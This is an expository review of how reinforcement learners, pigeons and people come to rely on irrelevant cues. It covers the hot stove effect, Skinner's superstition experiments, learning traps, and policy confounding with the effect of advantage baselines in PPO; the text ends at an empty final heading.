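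Bad luck can lead a learner to avoid a good action. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. It discovers that it has overrated an option by continuing to choose it, but it stops choosing options it underrates, so those mistakes persist.

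*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) showed that a learner can come to underestimate an option without giving it up altogether. Suppose an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average after the ten extra tries, whereas an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after the single extra try. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative. Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option.

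For cues, this suggests that mistaken avoidance should outlast mistaken attraction. A game player that happens to lose twice after jumping in front of a red wall may stop jumping near red walls and never find out that the colour was irrelevant. If it happens to win twice instead, it will keep jumping there, and its later results will show that red walls are nothing special. However, the effect depends on the setting. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk in experiments where the payoffs kept changing.

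### The river and the lightning

False beliefs can survive even among learners who are rational, patient and willing to experiment. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) illustrates this with a law from the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi. A person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. The accuser got the accused person's house if the accused drowned, but was put to death if the accused came out unhurt. The law makes sense only if the river is more likely to drown the guilty. In the paper's model, the river drowns the guilty and the innocent equally often, so guilt is an irrelevant variable.

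They asked why a society that could be persuaded of this would bother with a river and witnesses when it could simply teach that lightning strikes criminals. Their answer depends on who can test each belief and how often. Young people who have heard about the lightning will commit a few crimes to see what happens, because they have a lifetime to use what they learn. They find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and they stop believing the claim.

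The belief that the river lets the innocent float is harder to test. It keeps witnesses honest because they expect to be executed if they accuse someone falsely. A witness could discover that the belief is wrong only by accusing an innocent person, and gets the chance only after a crime. Crime is rare because truthfully accused criminals often drown, so crime isn't worth the risk. A witness who lied to test the belief would probably wait a long time for another chance to use the result, so even a patient witness doesn't try it.

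In the economists' terms, the false belief about lightning is one step off the usual path of play, because a single unusual act exposes it. The false belief about the river is two steps off, because exposing it takes a crime and then a lie. The economists prove that among sufficiently patient learners, the belief about the river can last but the one about lightning can't. The crime-free state depends on the threat to the witness. In a version where courts punish whoever is accused, a witness knows that lying is safe, and that state breaks down.

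The 2005 draft of *Superstition and Rational Learning* sets out the limits of this result. If crimes happen at a fixed rate for reasons unrelated to learning, witnesses who are patient enough will start to experiment, and the superstition will break down. For any given degree of patience, though, the superstition survives if the crime rate is low enough.

A reinforcement learner is usually in a worse position than these witnesses, because standard policy-gradient methods try unusual actions by chance, without estimating how useful the results would be to know. If a learner departs from its routine at random in 1% of its steps, it sees the result of a particular kind of departure at most once in 100 opportunities, and the result of two departures in a row at most once in 10,000. A mistaken response to a cue that appears only after an unusual move could therefore last a long time. A settled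 routine also narrows the range of situations the learner encounters, which can create new correlations.

### Exploration, noise and penalties

One remedy is an entropy bonus, which engineers often add to the reward to keep the policy's choices somewhat random. Mei and colleagues proved that without the bonus, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of policy updates. With the bonus, the policy converges exponentially fast, but to a slightly random policy.

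In the two-weight illustration, an entropy bonus of weight 0.2 drives w_z to zero for any p below 1, because the policy ends up with a logit of 5 whether the cue is right or wrong. Even after convergence, the policy fails 0.7% of the time. Convergence is exponential but can still be slow. At p = 0.9, the last part of the gap to the final policy halves only about every 26,000 updates. Raising the bonus to 0.5 cuts this to about 660 updates but raises the failure rate to 12%. At p = 1, the bonus doesn't separate the cue from the cause, because randomness in the actions doesn't produce episodes in which the two disagree.

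Noise in the cue itself does produce them. If a scrambled cue is right half the time, scrambling the cue in one episode in five would lower p from 1 to 0.9. Noise in the learning process helps with abandoned options too. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful adaptation makes a learner more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. Subtracting the average return may help as well. Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that the advantage gives less weight to the actions a policy already favours, which weakens the correlations created by the policy's own routine.

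Penalties on complexity are less dependable. A common one is proportional to the sum of the squares of the policy's weights. At p = 1 this favours the even split, because the squares of 2 and 2 add up to 8, while those of 4 and 0 add up to 16. At p = 0.9, a penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of squares stops w_c at about 4.8 and leaves w_z at about 0.9. The policy then keeps failing 2% of the time when the cue is wrong and 0.3% of the time when it is right. Without the penalty, w_c would keep growing and the cue's effect on behaviour would fade.

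A penalty on the complexity of the whole policy favours the simpler rule, which may be to follow the cue. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) analyses an idealised Bayesian learner that trades off simplicity against regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Depending on how many episodes it has seen, this learner may prefer a simple policy with higher regret to a complex one with lower regret. If following the cue is the simple policy, a preference for simplicity would keep it in place until enough failures had accumulated.

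### Where two weights are too few

The illustration assumes that the cue and the cause are equally strong and that the policy receives both as ready-made inputs. Either assumption may fail for a deep network, and relaxing them mostly makes the problem worse. The evidence for this comes from classifiers, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

The case where the cue and the relevant feature differ in strength is easier to handle. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a relevant feature of strength β_c and a cue of strength β_s that matches the label a fraction α of the time. The cue dominates early learning if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, so a cue that matches the label 90% of the time must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the relevant feature to dominate.

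In the illustration, the cue eventually fades if it ever disagrees with the cause. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the cue can persist despite such disagreements when the relevant information is spread over many inputs, as it is in an image. Classifying more images correctly then takes larger weights, presumably because a larger set contains more hard examples. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the many examples where it is right and the relevant inputs to correct the few where it is wrong. Gradient descent on such classifiers tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so it keeps the cue however long training lasts. If correcting the exceptions takes a sixteenth of the weight needed to classify everything without the cue, their bound implies that reversing the cue can eliminate the classifier's entire safety margin on the hardest examples.

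A deep network also has to construct its features from raw inputs, and it may construct the cue and the cause separately. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label was the product of ten particular entries, and the cue was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn. The networks developed a separate group of neurons for each product. When the cue matched the label about 60% of the time, the cue's neurons faded once the network had learned the real rule. When it matched much more often, they stayed, even with a penalty on the weights. The networks eventually learned the real rule perfectly even at 99% agreement, so a network can behave correctly and still contain neurons that compute the cue.

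The cue also delayed learning of the real rule. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues calculated that once a network has learned the cue, the gradient towards the real rule falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, where λ is how often the cue and the rule agree. That is 36% when they agree 90% of the time and about 4% when they agree 99% of the time.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the network, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers on images of digits with an added pixel as the cue. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, while a newer method, Muon, learns several features at a similar pace. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit itself was the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. The two-weight illustration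 has only one training rule, so it can't predict this kind of reversal, and its numbers are a poor guide to how long a particular network will keep a cue.

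## Experiments with animals and people

Animals and people also learn from reward. Psychologists were studying how they come to associate reward with irrelevant things long before engineers used it to train neural networks. Their experiments can separate influences on behavior that are hard to tell apart in a network, such as what a learner knows and what reward has taught it to do.

### Pigeons fed by the clock

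The best-known experiment is in B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed a ritual so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on how many times it occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had noticeably done these things before the regular feedings began.

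Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. If a bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, it does that thing more often. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when the hopper next appears, which strengthens the habit further. Short intervals between appearances should work best because they leave less time for the habit to go unrewarded, and Skinner found 15 seconds much more effective than a minute.

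Once a habit had formed, it took little food to maintain. One bird kept responding at a high rate with two minutes between feedings. Another, which had developed a sideways hop, hopped more than 10,000 times after Skinner stopped the timed feedings before it more or less quit. The hop came back when the feedings resumed. Skinner then extinguished it again and restarted the feedings, and the bird took to walking around the cage instead.

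The simplest policy-gradient rule can produce habits in much the same way. If every action earns the same positive reward, each update makes the action taken more likely, and the policy can drift until it takes one action nearly every time. Using the advantage instead of the raw return prevents this.

In Skinner's pigeon experiment, the irrelevant variable was the bird's own movement rather than a cue it observed. But every ritual except the turning was tied to a particular part of the cage, and most involved facing some feature of it. Skinner concluded that the birds had learned to respond to an aspect of their surroundings as well as to make a movement.

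### What the birds brought with them

Skinner's paper gave quantitative data for only one bird, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment and observed the birds much more closely. Four pigeons received food every 12 seconds, or at varying intervals averaging about 8 seconds, while an observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behaviour. Two of the birds spent more than 100 daily sessions on a single schedule.

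Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall. These "interim" activities varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, each bird switched to a "terminal" response and usually kept it up until the food arrived. In all four birds, the terminal response eventually became pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

Accidental reinforcement explains neither kind of behaviour well. The interim activities rarely coincided with food, so chance pairings are unlikely to have strengthened them. Before they began pecking, three of the four birds spent most of their first few sessions with their heads in the hopper opening, which coincided with food more often than any other behaviour. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird, which had not pecked in its first seven sessions, switched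 between the seventh and the eighth.

The time since the last feeding predicted behaviour better. By chance, the varying schedule contained no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited just over 13 seconds would not be fed for several more seconds. Two birds pecked slightly less around then, and one of them briefly went back to circling. Making the food depend on pecking a key, however, changed the overall pattern very little.

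Staddon and Simmelhag did not think their account covered every case, since other laboratories had seen birds persist for long periods in habits other than pecking. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later tested accidental reinforcement against rival explanations and favoured one based on how pigeons naturally search for food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that nearly all the pigeons in those experiments turned away from the hopper after eating, circled, and came back to step, bob their heads and press against the wall. The birds tended to do this even when being near the hopper in the last three seconds meant they lost the meal. Chickens on similar schedules scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

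Skinner stood by his original explanation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he describes repeating the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and calls the form of the ritual unpredictable. The observation has held up better than the explanation. Regular free food does produce stereotyped behaviour that does nothing to bring the food, but much of that behaviour is probably foraging. The best candidate for accidental reinforcement is still a single bird, the one that hopped. It hopped most as the next feeding approached, hopping is not an obvious way for a pigeon to feed, and a different habit appeared after the second extinction.

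A strange habit therefore does not show that reward created it. Pigeons inherit feeding behaviours, and a network that starts with random weights has no close equivalent. But random weights can also produce responses that reward never reinforced, as in Song and colleagues' linear control task.

### Three rewarded pecks

Other experiments first rewarded a behaviour with food, then gave food regardless of the behaviour. In *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) gave untrained pigeons food for each of their first three pecks at a key. After that, food came at irregular times whether they pecked or not, and the birds kept pecking. Gleeson and colleagues replicated the result in 1989.

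Three rewards is very few, but pigeons will also peck a lit key when pecking earns no reward. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, by Ingvarsson and Fernandez, describes how Brown and Jenkins lit a key just before each delivery of grain. The grain came whether or not the birds pecked, but 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials. Williams and Williams found that birds kept pecking even when a peck cancelled the food. Neuringer's experiment also involved coloured lights, so Ingvarsson and Fernandez think the lights, rather than accidental reinforcement, may have caused the pecking. They add that in many experiments where pigeons first learned to peck for food on a regular schedule, pecking fell once the food was free, often to almost nothing.

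Pigeons can often tell whether they caused something to happen. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a lit key sometimes went dark because the bird had pecked it and sometimes went dark by itself. The bird then chose one of two side keys to report whether it had caused the change, and it was right 80% to 90% of the time. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes a similar test with six pigeons. The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going off, less accurate when it was a blackout, and least accurate when it was food.

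Killeen's pigeons also favoured whichever report earned the larger reward. A pigeon may therefore act as if its behaviour brings food even though it can detect that it doesn't. Experimenters can't easily establish what a pigeon has detected, but they can tell people that something is irrelevant and check that they have understood.

### Features people know to be irrelevant

Rituals like those of Skinner's birds seem to be uncommon in people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which Ono gave 20 students three levers and rewarded them regardless of what they did. Only three students developed consistent habits. Researchers have had more success getting people to rely on features that they have to use when making a choice but that don't affect whether the choice is rewarded. They call this outcome-irrelevant learning.

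Shahar, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations*, tested 769 people aged 14 to 24. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract images. The chosen image led to one of two further pairs, usually the same one each time. Participants then chose an image from that pair and won either a play pound or nothing. The computer placed the images on the left or right at random, and participants pressed the matching arrow key. The chance of a reward depended on the image, not the key.

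When the same pair came up again, a reward raised the chance of choosing the same image by 37 percentage points if the image was still on the same side, but by only 21 points if it had moved. When a different pair came up, participants were still about 4 points more likely to press the same key after a reward than after no reward. Learning the value of each combination of image and key could explain the first result but not the second. This preference for the rewarded key carried over to the first stage of the next trial, and practice didn't reduce it. It was weaker in participants who used the task's structure more to plan their choices.

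Some of those participants may have misunderstood the task. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, tried to rule this out in four experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 504 people made repeated choices between two colours drawn from a set of four. Each colour had its own slowly changing chance of paying a coin, and coins counted towards a cash bonus. Each colour appeared on a random side of the screen. Before starting, participants had to answer every question correctly in a quiz about the rules. About half learned the rules through a story in which a wizard buys leaves for their colour and the wind decides where the leaves land.

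The clearest test uses trials in which neither colour from the previous trial is on offer. The last outcome then gives no useful information about the choice, so it shouldn't affect which side a person picks. The table shows how often people repeated the irrelevant feature on such trials, and on the equivalent trials in later experiments where colour was the irrelevant feature. It also gives λ, the estimated weight people gave to the relevant feature, where 1 means the irrelevant one had no influence.

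| Experiment | Participants | Irrelevant feature | Repeated after reward | Repeated after no reward | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 250 | Side | 48% | 43% | 0.87 |
| Story | 254 | Side | 47% | 44% | 0.94 |
| Roles reversed | 195 | Colour | 61% | 47% | 0.59 |
| Choice hidden during outcome | 129 | Side | 50% | 44% | 0.88 |
| Choice hidden, roles reversed | 190 | Colour | 60% | 48% | 0.78 |

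People tended to switch sides whatever the outcome, which is why the figures for side are at or below 50%. The difference between the two percentages measures the effect of reward. The story may have reduced the effect slightly, but the evidence is weak. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also re-analysed data from 50 people who had done a two-stage task with a similar story, and found the same pattern. Hiding the chosen option while the outcome was shown didn't remove the effect, so it can't depend on people seeing the reward next to the feature.

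These participants had been told that the feature was irrelevant and had passed a quiz on it, yet reward still changed how they treated it. Knowing that something is irrelevant is evidently not enough to stop it gaining value. Experiments with small game-playing networks can't show this, because a network that relies on a background may never have had any way to learn that the background was irrelevant.

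In another experiment, 158 people made 600 choices over three days, with the same colours throughout, and still showed no sign of learning to ignore the side. The estimate of λ was 0.89 on the first day and 0.83 on the third. The effect of a reward on repeating a side roughly doubled, from about 5 percentage points to about 10.

Relying on the side can only reduce accuracy, because it adds noise to the choice. In simulations, λ had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy, measured as how often the simulated chooser picked the better colour. Among people, the correlation was 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the three-day one, and those with lower λ earned smaller bonuses. Attentiveness may account for part of the human correlations, because people with higher λ also tended to follow their learned values more consistently. But inattention doesn't explain the tendency to repeat a rewarded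 side, because simulated choosers that ignored the side and chose at random on a third of trials didn't show it.

Colour had a larger effect than side when it was irrelevant, although an earlier study by Rmus and colleagues found no interference from colour. Participants in that study could choose without looking at the colour, whereas those in the newer experiments needed it to see which positions were available. A feature may therefore gain value because people have to use it to act, just as the maze learner of Suau and colleagues had to use its location to steer.

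People with a smaller working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind briefly, relied more on the irrelevant feature. *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features* had reported the same relationship. Remembering the instructions may help people suppress this reliance, but neither result shows that a smaller working memory causes it. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also suggest that suppressing it may not be worth the effort when the losses are small. Keeping track of an irrelevant feature could be useful if it might become relevant later. For instance, a disease could make the shape of an apple tree's leaves a sign of how its fruit tastes.

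The comparison with trained networks is limited. The side of the screen had no long-run correlation with reward, so people were responding to recent luck, and the effect of any one reward had largely faded after three trials. A network's reliance on a variable that does correlate with reward can last much longer, and it persists if engineers stop training the network before deploying it.

### Learning traps

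People can also miss something relevant because they avoid the experience that would reveal it. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives extensive experience a learning trap. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, describe the task that Rich and Gureckis used. Participants see pictures of bees and decide whether to approach each one. They gain 1 point for approaching a friendly bee, lose 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and neither gain nor lose points for avoiding a bee. The bees differ in their antennae, bodies, legs and wings, but only two of these features matter, and only one combination of the two is dangerous.

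Suppose the dangerous bees are the striped ones with six legs. In a set of 16 bees that covers every combination of features, four are dangerous. Someone who approaches every bee gets a net score of zero, while someone who knows the full rule scores 12. Someone who avoids all six-legged bees scores 8, never loses a point, and never discovers that the spotted six-legged bees are friendly.

Fewer than a quarter of participants learned the full rule when they saw outcomes only for bees they approached, and most settled on a single feature. When participants saw the outcome for every bee, most learned the full rule. Rich and Gureckis think that early losses lead people to blame one feature, attend mainly to it, and avoid every bee that has it, including those that would prove them wrong. The belief is self-confirming, like the one about the Babylonian river. This extends the hot stove effect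 from a single option to a whole class of options.

The number of legs matters when the bee is striped, so it is not strictly an irrelevant variable. But people in the trap also act on it among spotted bees, where it makes no difference.

People who avoid all six-legged bees may not correct the mistake by occasionally approaching one. Half of these bees give 1 point and half take away 3, so approaching one at random loses a point on average. Someone who looks only at the legs would take this as confirmation that six-legged bees are bad. To escape the trap, a person has to approach some of these bees and also notice their bodies. A policy-gradient learner with all the features as inputs can't ignore a feature in this way, because every update applies to the weights on all of them. This kind of trap may therefore be more of a problem for people, although a network can still fall into one if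 it stops approaching some kinds of bees.

Rich and Gureckis tried various interventions they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap. Liu et al. (2025) report that people in such traps often fail to notice when the rewards change. Li and colleagues had more success in an experiment with 215 adults when they showed participants the outcome for every bee. This roughly tripled participants' odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule during learning, and roughly quadrupled them in a final test without feedback.

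It also helped to change the payoffs so that participants gained 3 points for approaching a bee with the special combination and lost 1 for approaching any other bee. They still saw outcomes only for bees they approached, but their odds of using the full rule were about 4 times as high during learning as with the original payoffs, and about 8 times as high in the final test. In a second experiment, the advantage remained when participants knew the proportions of good and bad bees in advance.

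Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way losses attract attention. But the new payoffs also changed which mistakes people could see. With the original payoffs, people who use a one-feature rule wrongly avoid four friendly bees in every 16, and nothing reveals the error. With the new ones, they instead approach four bees that each lose them a point, and those losses could lead them to correct the rule. The one-feature rule scores 8 and the full rule 12 in both versions, so learning the full rule earns the same four extra points.

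Being more willing to explore may also help. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes three studies in which young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned the task's true structure better.

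## Experiments in which an agent's own routine creates the correlation

People who avoid every six-legged bee miss the evidence against their rule. A settled routine can also create a false correlation, an effect that Suau and colleagues call policy confounding. They posted their paper in 2023 and published a revised version at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024.

### A signal, two paths and a patch of ice

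Their main example is the maze with the green or purple signal, which they call the Frozen T-Maze. The learner starts at the left end, the only place where it can see the signal. Two goals lie at the far right. Reaching the goal of the signalled colour gives a reward of 1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. At each step the learner observes its location, and its network receives the last ten observations, so the signal is still available when it chooses a goal.

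Early in training, the learner wanders and can be almost anywhere in the maze under either signal, so only the signal indicates which goal is right. As training goes on, the step penalty favours short routes. Several routes are equally short, but once the learner has settled on one along the top for green and one along the bottom for purple, it can use its location instead of the signal without lowering its return.

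The test version of the maze has a patch of ice in the middle that moves the learner from the top row to the bottom, or vice versa. A learner that chooses its goal by location then goes to the wrong one.

The ice leaves the goals, the rewards and the meaning of the signal unchanged, and the learner could have taken the new route in the training maze. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, rather than a failure in a new kind of environment. They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy.

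### The definition

Let Φ(s) be the learner's representation of a state s, meaning the variables that it keeps and acts on. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

where R is the reward. It also does so if the two sides differ in the probabilities of what comes next instead of in the reward.

The left side is the reward that follows when the learner's routine brings it to a state with those values. The right side covers every state that shares those values, including states the routine never visits. For example, a representation might contain only the location. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always brings +1, because the learner goes there only after a green signal. But if somebody puts the learner there, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal, which the representation omits.

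Suau and colleagues prove that a routine can make a necessary variable look unnecessary only by confounding the representation that omits it. Suppose predicting the full task requires both the signal and the location, but a learner with a fixed routine can predict its rewards and next observations from the location alone. If the routine had not confounded this smaller representation, the location would predict correctly in every state of the maze, and the signal would never have been necessary. In an extreme case, a learner whose policy is never to leave the starting cell can predict everything that will happen to it without observing anything.

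A routine can also make a variable useful even though the task doesn't require it. In another of their examples, a learner crosses a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal, avoiding penalty cells, and observes both its location and the number of steps taken. Once it always makes the same moves, the step count determines its location, so it could choose each move from the step count alone. A single stray move would then make the step count misleading.

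They based this example on an observation by Song and colleagues in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. A network trained on 47 levels responded strongly to the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. A learner that saw only that corner still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues blacked out the corner during training, the average score on 11 unseen levels rose modestly, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

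### Three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues tested the idea in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small grids. In Key2Door, the learner has to pick up a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It observes only its location, so it has to remember whether it has the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key by the time it gets close to the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the learner observes its column and row, so it doesn't need memory. The best route stays in the top row, so the row reading never changes along it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the learner into the bottom row.

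The experiments compared PPO and DQN, with ten training runs of each. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from episodes the current policy produced. DQN is off-policy. It learns to predict the return from each action, and it trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that can include some taken under much older policies.

With PPO, the return on the test version at first rose along with the training return, then fell once the learner had committed to a particular route. This happened in all three grids. DQN still performed optimally on both the training and test versions long after it had found the best policy.

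The rise and fall suggest that PPO learners first acquired the right rule and then lost it. To check, Suau and colleagues ran a counterfactual test in which they switched only the colour of the signal in the network's ten observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right cell of the maze, but this had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Over the same period its effect at the starting cell kept growing, so the finished policy uses the signal to choose a path and then ignores it.

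Shared credit doesn't fully explain this. In the two-weight illustration, a cue and a cause that always agree keep whatever weights they have, so an established response to the signal should survive. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network forgets this response because thousands of updates on the same few routes keep changing the network, and nothing in those routes protects the response. The inputs may contribute too, since ten observations contain ten records of the location and only one of the signal.

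A lookup table would not have this problem in the same form, because it stores a separate entry for every combination of signal and location, so practice on one combination leaves the others unchanged. A network instead treats similar inputs alike, and the agent's routine determines which inputs it can treat alike without performing worse.

### Keeping other routes in the data

The DQN result depends on how far back the replay buffer goes. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, the return on the icy maze fell after the initial exploration phase. DQN began with entirely random actions, and the share of random actions dropped to zero over the first 20,000 steps. The large buffer still held the earliest of these steps at step 100,000. By step 30,000 the small one contained only the learner's routine, which made DQN close to an on-policy algorithm even though it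 is off-policy.

Continued exploration compensated for the small buffer. DQN again performed well on the icy maze when its final exploration rate was 0.1, which kept one action in ten random. PPO has no setting that fixes the exploration rate, so the researchers added noise to the environment by replacing the learner's action with a random one 20% of the time. PPO's return on the icy maze then did not drop after the policy had settled.

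Adding noise is an old remedy for a related problem. The Atari games that many researchers use as a benchmark were originally deterministic, so a program could reach state-of-the-art scores by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes. The paper proposed "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the player chooses.

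Noise and exploration worked in Diversion as they had in the maze, but not in Key2Door. The later version of Key2Door in Suau's 2025 paper suggests why. A learner that takes the best action 80% of the time has no key on only 0.3% of its visits to the cell next to the door, and one that does so 90% of the time has no key on less than 0.1%. To arrive without the key, the learner has to miss it at the start and then keep making wrong moves all the way along the corridor. In the Frozen T-Maze, a stray move or two takes it off its path. Random noise therefore breaks the correlation quickly in the maze but barely weakens the one in Key2Door.

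Too much noise, however, changes which policy is best, for example by making a short route along a cliff edge too dangerous. A real robot may also not be free to try random actions at all.

### What subtracting the average does

Suau's 2025 paper examines an easier remedy that many algorithms already include. It compares training on raw action values, which are the expected returns after taking an action in a state, with training on advantages, which are action values minus the average return for that state.

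In theory, subtracting a baseline from the return leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Suppose a policy goes right 90% of the time. The simple update rule multiplies the return by 0.1 when the policy goes right and by −0.9 when it goes left. This factor averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the average update.

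That cancelling happens only if the batch contains both actions. In a batch of ten steps, this policy has a 35% chance of going right every time. If the probability of going right on each step rises to 99%, that chance is 90%. When returns are positive, a batch like this can only push the policy further to the right, and the next batch is likely to be even more one-sided.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, called this committal behaviour. They gave a learner two actions, worth 1 and 0, and used a baseline of −1, which makes even the worthless action look rewarding. Depending on the size of the updates, 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs got stuck on the worthless action. These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes to rarely chosen actions, and the researchers proved a more favourable convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient.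 They also showed that the usual explanation of why baselines help, that they make the estimates less noisy, is incomplete. In one three-action problem, the baseline that minimised noise could leave the learner permanently on a worse action, while a noisier one always led it to the best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concluded that subtracting the average return helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

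Suau applied this to confounded representations. Let Q(s, a) be the raw value of taking action a in state s, and let P be the probability of finding the learner in that state and taking that action, given only what its representation contains. Then

advantage = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where Q̃ is the average value of all the other state-action pairs that look the same to the learner. The formula follows from the definition of an average. The baseline is P × Q(s, a) + (1 − P) × Q̃, and subtracting it from Q(s, a) leaves the product above. The more routine a pair is, the closer P gets to 1 and the smaller its advantage.

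Key2Door shows the effect in numbers. In the 2025 version the observation includes whether the learner has the key. Suau worked out what happens next to the door if the representation has dropped that reading and kept only the location. Moving on to the door has a raw value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages change as the policy improves:

| Probability of taking the best action | Visits on which the learner has the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without it |
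|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw values, each routine success counts for 1 and a keyless mistake counts for 0, so the successes keep strengthening the link between the location and the move. With advantages, a thousand routine successes at the 90% level count for about 6 in total, while a single keyless mistake counts for almost −1.

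The factor 1 − P accounts for only part of this shrinkage. For a routine success, it falls about sixfold between the first and last rows, from 0.58 to 0.10, while the advantage falls about fiftyfold. The rest of the shrinkage occurs because the alternatives get better as the policy improves, since a competent learner that steps back from the door soon returns to it.

At the 90% level, even a learner that correctly turns back without the key gets a negative advantage, −0.235, because the baseline comes almost entirely from visits with the key. The mistake gets a penalty about four times as large, so the learner has to find the right action from the difference between the two penalties.

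PPO trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three grids, but PPO trained on raw values did poorly in the test versions. REINFORCE gave similar results. Swapping the key reading or the signal, as in the earlier study, showed that the learners trained on advantages kept using those variables, while the learners trained on raw values came to ignore them over much of the grid.

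The learners in the Frozen T-Maze also differed in the routes they took. The one trained on raw values settled on one path for each signal, while the one trained on advantages kept using a variety of equally short routes. This makes the result harder to interpret. Advantages may protect the learner by giving more weight to rare, informative steps, which is Suau's explanation, or they may simply keep it from committing to a route, so that its location never becomes a reliable stand-in for the signal. The work by Chung and colleagues suggests that the second effect should occur as well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

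### Batch size and a default setting

A larger batch is more likely to contain an unusual step, so larger batches should help a learner that trains on raw values. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

PPO normally trains on advantages, yet it failed in the original study. Suau hypothesises that it failed because most versions of PPO normalise the advantages by default, rescaling them within each batch before the update. If a batch consists of routine steps with advantages around 0.006, normalisation makes them as large as those in any other batch and undoes the shrinkage. PPO again failed the Key2Door test with normalisation on, but passed with it off.

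Some of PPO's trouble in the earlier comparison with DQN therefore seems to have come from the rescaling and not from learning on-policy as such. Knowing that an algorithm uses advantages is also not enough to tell whether it has this protection.

The formula assumes that the learner estimates action values from the returns it actually receives, which depend on the full state. It no longer holds in this form if the estimates come from a network that itself ignores the key. Suau doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation or draw conclusions about more complex tasks.

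### Larger tasks

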